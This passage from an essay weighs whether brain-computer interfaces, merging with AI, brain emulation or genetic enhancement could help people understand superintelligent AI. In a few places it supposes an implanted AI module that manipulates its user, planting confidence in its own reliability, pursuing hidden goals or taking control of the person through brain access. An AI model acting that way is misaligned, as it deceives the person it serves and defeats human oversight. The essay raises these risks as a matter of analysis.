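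"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" concludes that a direct connection to Elon Musk's brain would run at about 10 bits a second, the same rate as human thought, so he could use a telephone instead. The senses take in far more. The paper estimates that the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, nearly all of which the brain discards.

The figure of 10 is approximate. Their own table includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages, though the same paper puts comfortable English narration at 13. The estimates differ partly because they account for the predictability of language to different degrees. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) found a limit of only 3 to 4 bits a second in a laboratory task that required people to select and prioritise information.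 But even if the figure of 10 is several times too high or too low, that makes little difference to Musk's plan, which needs the mind to have a huge amount of unused speed.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) of the New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. He thought including them would raise the rate enormously. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and following an explanation is presumably one.

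Angle makes a different objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A speed camera needs a sharp image to read a number plate, though the plate contains only a few characters. Similarly, an implant may need to record a great deal of brain activity to extract 10 useful bits. Angle also points out that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is nothing like seeing it. He works for Paradromics, which promotes high-capacity implants, but both points are sound and give good reasons to build better devices for patients. Neither suggests that such devices would make anyone think faster.

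The more serious gap is that all these measurements rely on behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the mind might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that behaviour never shows, and says its size is unknown. But he doubts that people could use it freely. A word may become active in the brain because a person wants to say it, has just read it, or is trying not to say it, so the user has to confirm which words they intended. If a decoder offered ten possible sentences every second, choosing between them would become the bottleneck.

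Even if Musk were right, though, a faster connection might not help people much in understanding a superintelligence. By Zheng and Meister's figures, a person who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The thousand AI copies in the earlier example would write that much in about two days, so a person with a connection ten times faster would still leave nearly all their output unread.

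A good explanation may need very few bits. "Each odd number fits around two sides of the previous square" is about 60 characters, or roughly 60 bits. A reader can finish it in a few seconds but might need several minutes with a pencil to see why it explains the sum of the odd numbers. The explanation works only because the reader already knows about squares and counting. Jiang similarly observes that a few words can convey a lot in conversation because the speakers share so much background.

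### The format of a thought

Nick Bostrom raised a related objection in *Superintelligence*. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, by his figure, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. He argued that sending the brain more data would do little for thinking or learning unless the brain also got better at extracting meaning from it. He added that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so there is no standard format for passing them between brains.

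In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that screens already send information from the internet into the brain. They argue that to teach people faster than reading does, an implant would have to connect in the right way with their thoughts, unspoken beliefs and existing skills, and that scientists are a long way from knowing the "data format" of any of these. They don't claim that such an implant is impossible, and they support efforts to make people smarter.

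A file works on two computers because both interpret it by the same rules. Suppose researchers recorded every neuron that fired when Anna first understood why adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square. They couldn't make the same neurons fire in Ben, because his neurons don't correspond one to one with hers. Even if they found rough equivalents, Anna's insight depends on connections to what she knows about squares, and Ben's knowledge is connected differently.

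Some evidence suggests that people's representations differ but can be matched. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories people were listening to. Training the decoder took about 16 hours of scanning per person, and a decoder trained on other people worked barely better than chance. The group has since adapted a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scanning. So the formats may have enough in common for an AI system to learn to translate between them, at least for reading ideas from a brain. To write an idea into a brain, the system would also need to predict which changes to the brain would produce it, and it couldn't learn that from recordings alone.

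Skills may be harder still. Jiang argues that a pianist's brain activity would be little use to somebody with different hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might make practice more efficient, but it wouldn't replace it. However, he leaves aside knowledge that doesn't involve the body, so his argument doesn't rule out uploading a proof.

The cochlear implant is the best counterexample to the format objection. It sends sound to the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes, in place of thousands of hair cells. Many people say that speech sounds robotic or unintelligible at first, but after some months of practice, most adults who lost their hearing later in life can follow speech in a quiet room. Engineers didn't need to know the brain's format for words, because the brain learned to interpret the implant's signals.

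This shows that a brain can adapt to a strange new input, which is encouraging for implant designers. But these users already knew a spoken language. Adults who were born deaf and never learned one usually understand far less speech with the same device. Both groups receive sound from the implant, but only the first has the concepts needed to turn it into words.

A person's brain would have to process even a perfect translation of a superintelligence's reasoning. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) presents a simple model of this constraint. Kitamura assumes that people genuinely consent to a decision only if their own brains do the thinking that decides it. In the model, information can't flow between brain and machine faster than the brain can process it, so a bigger machine doesn't raise the limit. Kitamura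 suggests adding lab-grown brain tissue instead. This conclusion follows almost directly from his assumption, and people who count the machine as part of the person's mind would reject that assumption. But if understanding has to take place in the brain, the same limit applies to it.

### Which limits an interface could lift

Of the three limits on understanding, time is the one a brain-computer interface is most likely to ease, though not by much for a healthy person. It could save the seconds people spend typing a question or finding a page. But it wouldn't speed up reading if reading speed is limited by how fast people understand language, as Brysbaert's findings suggest.

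An interface could help with memory by retrieving a note the moment somebody needed it, but the person could still relate only about four things at once. Raising that number would mean changing the circuits that hold ideas in mind, but memory experiments so far have only helped people remember what they saw.

Giving people new concepts looks like the most distant use of these devices. A device could supply a concept directly only if its designers, or an AI system working for them, knew how to build that concept into a particular brain. Otherwise it could only present examples for the person to learn from, which a screen can also do. If McGinn is right about cognitive closure, examples wouldn't be enough for some concepts.

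A more modest use of implants may be the most promising. Jiang notes that they can detect signs of attention, fatigue, surprise and error. An AI system that noticed your confusion at one step of an argument could explain that step differently before you realized you were lost. Good teachers do something similar by watching students' faces, so researchers would need to test whether an implant does this better than a camera or a few well-chosen questions.

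### A test for understanding

If a company claimed that its interface could put a machine's idea into a person's mind, a convincing test would need an idea that people don't already have and answers that somebody can check. One of AlphaZero's chess concepts would meet both requirements.

Researchers could randomly divide volunteers with implants into three groups. The first would receive the concept through the interface, and the second would study it on a screen for the same length of time. The third would receive stimulation with no content, to show how much people improve just because they expect to. The researchers would then disconnect everyone from the machine and test them on new positions. Some should look different from the examples but depend on the same idea, and others should look similar but contain a detail that makes the idea fail.

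Disconnecting the machine is essential, because a device that transmitted the right moves would also produce perfect scores. Someone who regards the machine as part of the volunteer's mind might object, which raises the separate question of whose understanding it is. A volunteer who had received only data would recognise the old positions but do no better than the third group on the new ones. Volunteers who understood the idea should also be able to say which small change to a position would make a sacrifice unsound, and a chess program could check their answers.

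The researchers should also ask the volunteers how confident they are. A device that writes to the brain might make people feel strongly that they understand something when they don't, and niplav warns that an AI system with such access could use it to take control of the person. If volunteers feel certain but score no better than the third group, the device may be giving them false confidence.

If the third group solved 30 per cent of the new positions and the first group solved 50 per cent, about 90 independent answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. One person's answers aren't fully independent, so 30 people solving a few positions each would be better than eight people solving a dozen each. If the second group did as well as the first, the interface would have conveyed the idea, but no better than a screen.

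## Who does the understanding when a person merges with a machine

Suppose engineers had solved all the problems of connecting brains to computers. Ines is a mathematician who wants to understand a machine's proof that a certain kind of fluid always flows smoothly. The key step depends on how nine quantities affect each other, and like most people she can relate only about four at once. A computer has verified the proof, so she knows it is correct, but she can't see why it works or whether the same idea would apply to a thicker fluid. An AI module can relate all nine quantities. Engineers could join it to her in several ways, and it isn't obvious that she would understand the proof in any of them.

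### A tool she can consult

In the simplest arrangement, the module runs on Ines's phone. She asks it whether the idea works for a thicker fluid and gets the answer yes. Most people would say she now has an answer but understands no more than before.

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) defend "active externalism", the view that things outside the body can be part of a person's thinking if they play an active enough role in it. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook he always carries. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They rely on the parity principle, which Wheeler treats as central to the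 case for extended minds. Roughly, if a process would count as thinking inside someone's head, it should also count as thinking when it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers thought only some useful objects qualify as part of a person's mind. Otto has to have the notebook with him constantly, find things in it easily and automatically believe what he reads. They also suggested, less firmly, that he should have consciously accepted each fact before it went into the notebook. Ines's module could meet the first three conditions, but it fails the last because she has never accepted the reasoning behind its answers.

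That may not matter, because the module is more like a calculator than a notebook. Gertler considers the claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain more contentious than the claim that a calculator somebody always carries could be part of how they think. Ines's case needs only the claim about calculators, but Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa dispute even that. They object that being connected to a thinker doesn't make an object part of the thinking, any more than a mathematician's pencil does mathematics.

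But even if the module is part of Ines's mind, she might still not understand the proof. Your brain recognises faces by a process that belongs to your mind, yet you can't say how it works. She might be just as unable to say how the module works.

Some philosophers think that understanding requires a person's own grasp of the reasons. Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is true involves abilities such as explaining it in your own words, drawing the conclusion from the reasons, and doing the same in a similar case. Being told the reason isn't enough to give you these abilities. If a doctor tells you that a drug is dangerous because of your kidneys, you know the reason, but you may have no idea what it implies for somebody with a different kidney disease. Ines lacks understanding by this standard. A supporter of extended minds could answer that Ines and her phone together have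 all these abilities, and the two sides would then disagree about whether Ines must have them herself.

### Answers that arrive as hunches

Now suppose surgeons implant the module in Ines. She no longer has to ask it anything. When she thinks about a thicker fluid, she just feels sure that the idea will work.

Moving the module into her head shouldn't make any difference by itself. Supporters of the parity principle think location is irrelevant. Some of their critics apply the same principle in reverse and argue that if the module wasn't part of her thinking when it was in her pocket, putting it in her skull doesn't make it part of her thinking. The move does change how the answers reach her.

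The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a similar case in 1990. A surgeon secretly gives Mr Truetemp an implant that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He is always right and has no idea why. Lehrer argued that Truetemp doesn't even know the temperature. Many philosophers disagree because his beliefs are so reliable, but it would be very odd to say that he understands why the day is hot.

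Ines's hunches cover much more than Truetemp's. If you asked her about a hundred new fluids, she would be right every time. If understanding means being able to apply a reason to a new case, she seems to have it. A chess grandmaster's feeling that an attack will succeed is also a hunch, and it usually comes from a good understanding of chess.

One way to find out would be to switch off the module and test Ines again. That is a good test of whether the module has taught her something, but a less fair test of whether it has become part of her. If an injury destroyed the part of her brain that she uses for algebra, she would fail an algebra exam, but nobody would conclude that she had never understood algebra.

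A better test might be to leave the module running and send Ines a false hunch, so that she feels sure the idea works for a fluid where it fails. A hunch that comes from her own understanding is connected to other things she knows, which gives her some chance of noticing a mistake. For example, a grandmaster who feels sure of a sacrifice can look for the reply that refutes it. If Ines accepts false hunches as readily as true ones, she is only receiving answers, even if they feel like insight.

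She might not realise this. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. For the rest, they usually gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Ines's brain might similarly make up reasons for the hunches it got from the module, and she could then sincerely tell a government that she understood the proof.

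The module could be more useful if it directed her attention to patterns in the proof instead of sending her conclusions. Suppose the nine quantities form three groups of three, and the quantities in each group always rise and fall together. Once she saw this for herself, she would have only three things to relate, and she would understand the step even with the module switched off. But the module would then be teaching her, and this works only if the proof contains such a pattern.

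### When the module does most of the thinking

With a closer connection, signals might pass between Ines's brain and the module so quickly that nobody could tell where her question ended and the module's answer began. Carl Shulman, who worked with Bostrom on the early estimates for embryo selection, doubts that the human part of such a system would stay important for long. He argues that AI research would keep improving the machine while the brain stayed much the same, so human-AI cyborgs would become "basically AI systems" (Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*).

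To see how quickly this could happen, suppose that Ines's brain and the module start by doing equal shares of the work, and the module's capacity doubles every year. After *n* years, her brain does 1/(1 + 2^*n*) of the work, which is a ninth after three years and less than a thousandth after ten.

A person who does only a small share of the thinking in a merged system may still understand its reasoning. Zheng and Meister estimate that conscious thought already handles only a minute fraction of the information that reaches a person's eyes. Her small share can still matter if she chooses the questions and can overrule the answers.

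Overruling the module would increasingly be a mistake. Suppose Ines and the module disagree about 100 questions, and the module is right about 98 of them. Unless she can tell which two it got wrong, using her veto will make the results worse, and anybody who cares about the results will want to take the veto away. Something like this happened to the humans on the chess teams. A comment on *We have to Upgrade* describes "cyborg periods", when a person with an AI beats the AI alone, and says they end in each field once the AI does better without help. An article in The Conversation similarly predicts that there may be less and less reason to include people in brain-machine systems.

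If it is enough for the combined system to understand the proof, even when Ines's brain contributes very little, then merging has achieved nothing, because the machine presumably understood its own proof before anybody connected it to her. If a human being has to do the understanding, Shulman's point is that the human part hasn't grown.

Shulman thinks enhancement could still be useful, but only early on, by helping people make better decisions about the first very capable AI systems, because it couldn't keep people competitive with AI afterwards. He also suggests that brain-computer interfaces might have a use unrelated to intelligence, which is to let the leaders of the United States and China verify that each is telling the truth about a treaty on AI.

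### Trusting a part of your own mind

People would want to merge with a machine because they couldn't follow its reasoning and so couldn't tell whether to trust it. But connecting their brains to it would be reckless unless they already had good reason to trust it. Shulman objects to giving an advanced AI "read-write access to human brains" for this reason.

Ines can compare an ordinary adviser's advice with her own opinion, but after a merger, the module may have shaped that opinion. If it can make her feel sure of an answer, it can presumably also make her feel sure that it is reliable, so her confidence is not evidence that the answer is right or the module reliable. One of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind is that he automatically believes what is written in it. The better the module meets that condition, the less Ines will question its output.

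If Ines worries that a superintelligence has goals of its own, and developers trained the module in the same way, the module may have the fault she was hoping to detect. People face a similar problem with memory, which they can't check without relying on it at some point, but they have no particular reason to think it is working against them.

Not every device raises this problem. According to The Conversation, people trust a calculator because it always does what they want, and the errors are nearly always their own. Modern AI systems are less predictable. Changing less than 1 per cent of a picture of a person can make some of them classify it as a bicycle, which would be alarming in an implant meant to help airport guards spot dangerous passengers. An implant that did only arithmetic would be much easier to trust, and people could test it before merging with it.

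So a weaker module that people understood well could avoid the circle. Suppose the implant only stored Ines's nine quantities and returned them on request. Engineers could inspect its design and test it with random numbers. If they found no errors in 10,000 representative tests, they could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below about 3 in 10,000.

A sheet of paper can also store nine quantities, and it hasn't helped Ines relate them. A module that let her do so would have to change how her brain combines ideas, which engineers would find much harder to specify and test than storage. A device between these two may be useful. It could calculate exactly how each quantity changes when she alters another, and present the result as something she can feel or see. Engineers could check those calculations, and she would still have to notice the pattern herself.

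Ines might also proceed in stages, using a simple module to help her check a slightly better one, and so on. Each module would have to be simple enough for her to understand with the help of the earlier ones. Small chances of error would add up, as they do when people split a question into many parts. A faulty module would be worse than one wrong answer, because she would use it to check the next module.

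### Extending a brain that runs as software

Whole brain emulation could avoid attaching an unfamiliar machine that sends answers to the brain. Engineers would copy Ines's brain into software and then enlarge the circuits that hold ideas in mind, until she could relate nine quantities as easily as four. If this worked, the emulated Ines would see for herself why the proof holds, be able to apply the idea to other fluids, and have a fair chance of spotting a false hunch. The case that she understands would be much stronger than with any of the implants. Shulman also expects emulation to be far more powerful than brain-computer interfaces.

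Running an emulation faster wouldn't achieve this on its own. At 1,000 times the normal speed, the emulated Ines could do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and ten such emulations could read as fast as the thousand AI copies in the earlier example write. But Ines would still lose track when trying to relate nine quantities at once. The extra time would let her search for a simplifying pattern, like the three groups of three. If there wasn't one, she would still fail, but in less time.

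To think better, Ines would need a different brain, and somebody would have to know what to change. Copying a brain doesn't require knowing how it thinks, so the engineers might have a perfect emulation of her without knowing how to improve it. They could experiment on copies and discard the failures, though each copy might be a conscious person. Shulman also sees a risk that researchers who learned how parts of the brain work could use that knowledge to build a new kind of AI before anyone had emulated a particular person.

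### Whether Ines would survive

The emulated Ines might understand the proof without being the woman who wanted to understand it. The philosopher Susan Schneider raises this problem for anybody who hopes to keep up with AI by merging with it (Schneider 2019, in *The Future of the Mind*). She imagines somebody who adds a chip for working memory, later another to connect to the internet, and then more enhancements, and she asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

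In *Should You Merge With A.I.?* she argues that everyone has essential properties, without which they would cease to exist. Knowingly giving one up would be "tantamount to suicide", even if the being that took your place were superintelligent. Since philosophers don't agree on which properties are essential, you can't tell which enhancements would kill you. She accepts that a few chips probably wouldn't. According to TNW (2019), she follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in finding it unclear whether a person would cease to exist at 15 per cent replacement or 75, because "Any choice seems arbitrary".

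This is a good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't show that merging would be fatal. If every place to draw the line is arbitrary, there may be no line. In *Mind Uploading* (2014, excerpted from a 2010 paper), Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that people could survive. In his example, engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. Losing 1 per cent surely doesn't end Dave's existence. If he survives every month, he still exists after 100 months, when none of his original brain is left.

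Chalmers also thinks Dave would stay conscious. If his consciousness faded, Dave might at some stage see in black and white while insisting that colours looked as bright as ever, because the new circuits would make him behave just as before. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a conscious person could be so wrong about their own experience. It seems even less likely that replacing a single neuron would make consciousness vanish all at once.

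Chalmers also gives an argument that an emulation would not be the original person. Suppose engineers scan Dave without harming him and start the emulation while he is still sitting in the room. The man in the chair seems to be Dave, and the emulation seems to be a copy. But if it is only a copy while he is alive, it is hard to see how destroying his brain could turn it into him. One reply is that Dave survives as both, as he might if surgeons could put the two halves of his brain into separate bodies. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before having one. He is reasonably confident that people would survive only if their brains were replaced gradually.

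Chalmers argues that there is no obvious difference in principle between replacing a brain over months, over seconds or in an instant. Some critics use this reasoning against the view that a person survives gradual replacement, since somebody who is sure that instant replacement is death should conclude that slow replacement is too. In a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. In a 2020 survey about uploading itself, 54 per cent chose death and 27 per cent survival.

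Chalmers's main argument depends on each new circuit doing exactly what the old tissue did, but Ines wants circuits that do more. In a separate, much shorter argument, he says it is reasonable to think she would survive enhancement if engineers rebuilt her mind one component at a time and each stage had enough psychological continuity with the one before. That is plausible, since children grow into adults with very different minds. But it depends on how much continuity is enough, and Schneider says nobody can answer that.

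If Schneider's fears are justified, Ines dies and somebody else understands the proof. That would be terrible for Ines, but it might not matter much to people who need an interpreter. They need someone who understands the machine, shares enough of their concepts to explain it and cares what happens to them, and that doesn't have to be the person who volunteered. Gradual replacement might keep Ines alive but only give her hunches she can't explain, in which case she survives without understanding anything new.

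Chalmers notes that some theorists think only living tissue can be conscious. If they are right, an emulation of Ines would not experience seeing why the proof works. It might still have every ability on Hills's list, so whether anyone understood the proof would depend on whether understanding requires conscious experience.

### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Both have to produce the same outputs as a brain, but an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. If you trained a language model on somebody's diary and asked about a childhood event that wasn't in it, the model would probably invent a memory. An emulation of that person would either remember the event or report that it couldn't. A simulation of Ines might make all the right remarks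 about the proof without understanding any of it.

Nobody has yet built a complete emulation of any animal. The most advanced work is on fruit flies. In 2024, researchers published a map of the connections between all 139,255 neurons in a female fly's brain. Two maps published in 2026 also include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes the June map, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* describes the September map, which covers more than 166,000 neurons.

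Antipov explains that a map of connections doesn't show how strong they are or how they change with learning. To turn the 2024 map into a working model, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same electrical properties and estimated the strength of each connection from the number of contacts. When they switched on the model's sugar-detecting neurons, activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its feeding tube. The model made 164 testable predictions, and 91 per cent were correct, though they concerned only feeding and cleaning the antennae.

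In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly, and released a video of it walking, grooming and eating in a virtual world. Within three weeks, Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington released a "digital sphinx", a virtual fly body controlled by a simulated brain of a worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs. The team had trained a small network to translate the worm's brain activity into fly steps. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes an outside scientist who thinks that almost any random network might have worked. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". According to Antipov, Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper about the fly by mid-October.

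Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an emulation is faithful. Carboncopies argues that researchers have to compare the activity inside the model with activity in real brains. If engineers had copied Ines's brain badly, the emulation might still say that it felt fine and understood the proof.

Mapping larger brains is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the biggest piece of mouse brain mapped in this detail is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons, out of roughly 70 million in the whole brain. In humans, researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that sample. No method can yet record more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

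Computing power is less of an obstacle to simulating a human brain than data, but running a simulation faster than a living brain is still a distant prospect. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The researchers had to guess the wiring from a coarse brain scan, and the simulation took two minutes to produce one second of activity. It would have to run 120,000 times as fast to be 1,000 times faster than a living brain.

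The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on measurements that scientists will collect over five years, though it is unclear how useful the model would be. A model could learn to predict brain activity without reproducing what causes it, and would then be a simulation.

Learning may be the most serious omission in today's models for someone in Ines's position. Living brains store what they learn largely by changing the connections between neurons, but the connections in Shiu's fly model are fixed. An emulation of Ines with fixed connections might hold a few ideas in mind briefly, but it could read the whole proof and remember none of it.

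## Whether enhancement could come in time, and for whom

AI systems improve noticeably every few months, but genetic methods for raising intelligence would take decades to help because the children have to grow up. A child from an embryo chosen today would be ready to do research around 2050, with perhaps five extra IQ points. Methods that work on adults avoid this delay, but so far none has made a healthy adult much better at following an argument.

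### How fast the machines are moving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour has a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour. In June 2026 Anthropic said this horizon was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to 64 hours in two years. If it doubled every 131 days, as METR (2026) estimated in January, it would grow to about 48 hours.

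Later work supports the doubling rate better than the exact horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of two in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

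In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

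AI progress may even be speeding up. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders can't judge it.

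Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He calculates from the companies' own data that AI systems reach 80 per cent success only on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times the OpenAI figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a more favourable picture because it accepts more failures. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent.

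This dispute matters a lot for forecasts of the next two years but little for a plan that takes until 2050. If horizons double every four months, correcting a 33-fold exaggeration delays the forecast by only 20 months. Naam also thinks real-world progress is much slower, but even if his 16-minute horizon doubled only every two years, it would exceed 1,000 hours by 2050, about half a year of full-time work. Children born now could catch up only if progress nearly stopped.

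Some forecasters expect much less time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as expecting AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027. It adds that even most people who fear AI risks think the extreme ones are a few years away. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but not the most likely outcome. He advises against plans that work only if it comes that soon or only if it doesn't. Genetic enhancement would not be ready by 2027, so on its own it could help only if superintelligence arrives much later.

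### Long tasks and hard reasoning

A time horizon measures how long people take to do a task, not how hard it is to follow someone else's work on it. Sorting 5,000 receipts by date might take two days, but anyone could follow the work. A proof that there are infinitely many primes fits in a short paragraph, and many beginners find it baffling.

METR also observed that AI agents struggled more with stringing many actions together than with the single steps. A longer time horizon may therefore mostly mean that a machine loses track of a long task less often. People trying to follow its work would run out of time, but they wouldn't necessarily meet an idea they couldn't grasp. A machine's horizon could also stay the same while it develops a concept that nobody understands.

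The length of a machine's output isn't a good measure either. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If that is right, more than 99 per cent of the lines facing a reader of the first version were unnecessary.

The trend indicates how little time people may have, without measuring how wide the gap in understanding will be when that time runs out. Enhanced people might follow even a machine with a very long horizon if it reasoned in familiar concepts and explained itself well.

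### Halting AI first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, don't think enhancement could keep people level with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they compare augmented humans to cyborg horses. A horse that could keep up with a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody could have built one when the Model T appeared in 1908, or for many years afterwards. Even if an implant let someone run ten computers by thought, they say, an AI could run a million and work ten thousand times faster. They also worry that partial discoveries about how brains store ideas would help AI researchers first.

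They still want people to become smarter, but for a different purpose. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that alignment is probably solvable but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely seems right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely thought they were learning to make gold. People in most sciences discover their mistakes by failing and trying again, but they think the first serious mistake with a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again.

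Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, mostly by thinking. More capable people might also notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they wouldn't. Given years or decades, many such people could work out how to "build not grow" a superintelligence. Developers grow present models by training them, and nobody writes the resulting reasoning. The designers of a built system would understand its parts from the start.

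All this requires governments to stop frontier AI development first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced researchers couldn't win a race against AI companies. The original argument for enhancement assumed that somebody would build the machine anyway, and requiring a halt abandons that assumption.

It also changes what people need to understand. Suppose a programmer writes a route planner that always extends the shortest unfinished route. The first route to reach the destination must be the shortest, because every other route is already at least as long. The programmer knows this without tracing the program's steps through a million junctions. Designers might similarly understand why a superintelligence's conclusions are sound and why its goals stay fixed, even if they couldn't follow its reasoning about medicine. They wouldn't need to match the machine's intelligence or speed, and they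 could reach this understanding before anyone switched it on.

That would be a much better use of enhanced people than having them try to keep up with a machine, but nobody has shown that such a design exists. A system as capable as today's models may need more learned details than any designer could keep track of. Even if the plan worked, most people still wouldn't understand the machine's conclusions, though they would have a good reason to trust them.

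Yudkowsky and Soares probably also expect too much of intelligence. They hope enhanced researchers would reach the point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed". But Einstein spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. The studies of very able children didn't test whether the children knew when they were wrong.

The halt would also have to last until about 2060 if the first enhanced children started work in 2050 and needed ten years. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a voluntary slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A worldwide halt of over thirty years would ask for much more. It would also give unenhanced researchers more than thirty years to find a solution, and enhancement would matter only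 if they failed.

### Whether AI help would arrive first

OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028. Even if the company missed this date by ten years, AI help would come long before the enhanced children grew up. The AI could also run as thousands of copies, and its help wouldn't depend on a halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous. They add that developers have no known correct solutions to train it on and no way to check whether its proposals are safe. Newsroom America partly supports the second point. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time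 to confirm. The results on philosophical arguments suggest that AI is still weak at some of the work alignment may require.

But AI might help with many parts of alignment research without solving the whole problem. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed on their own at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, compared with 25 per cent of tasks in writing code to run finished models. People can check much of this work. The disagreement is then whether enough small, checkable pieces of work can produce a safe superintelligence, or whether the hardest part will always be a judgement that nobody can check.

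Enhanced researchers would pose a similar problem, because ordinary people couldn't check their proposals either. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is less serious because enhanced people would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. That is a good reason to expect them to mean well, but a weaker one to expect their theories to be right.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention that AI built specifically for biotechnology might speed up work on enhancement. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that a powerful genetic method could be technically ready in 5 to 10 years if somebody spent $200 million to $1 billion. The children would then need 20 to 25 years to grow up, for a total of 25 to 35 years. One commenter there expects superintelligence in 6 to 30 years, so the two ranges overlap only between 25 and 30 years. The same commenter guesses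 that large gains are about 50 years away, because he expects nobody to try bigger changes until one lightly modified generation has grown up safely.

### How enhancement could lower or raise the risk

Benson-Tilsen has listed reasons why enhancement might lower the risk from AGI and, separately, reasons why it might raise the risk. He believes enhancement would lower it, and wrote the second list partly to test that view.

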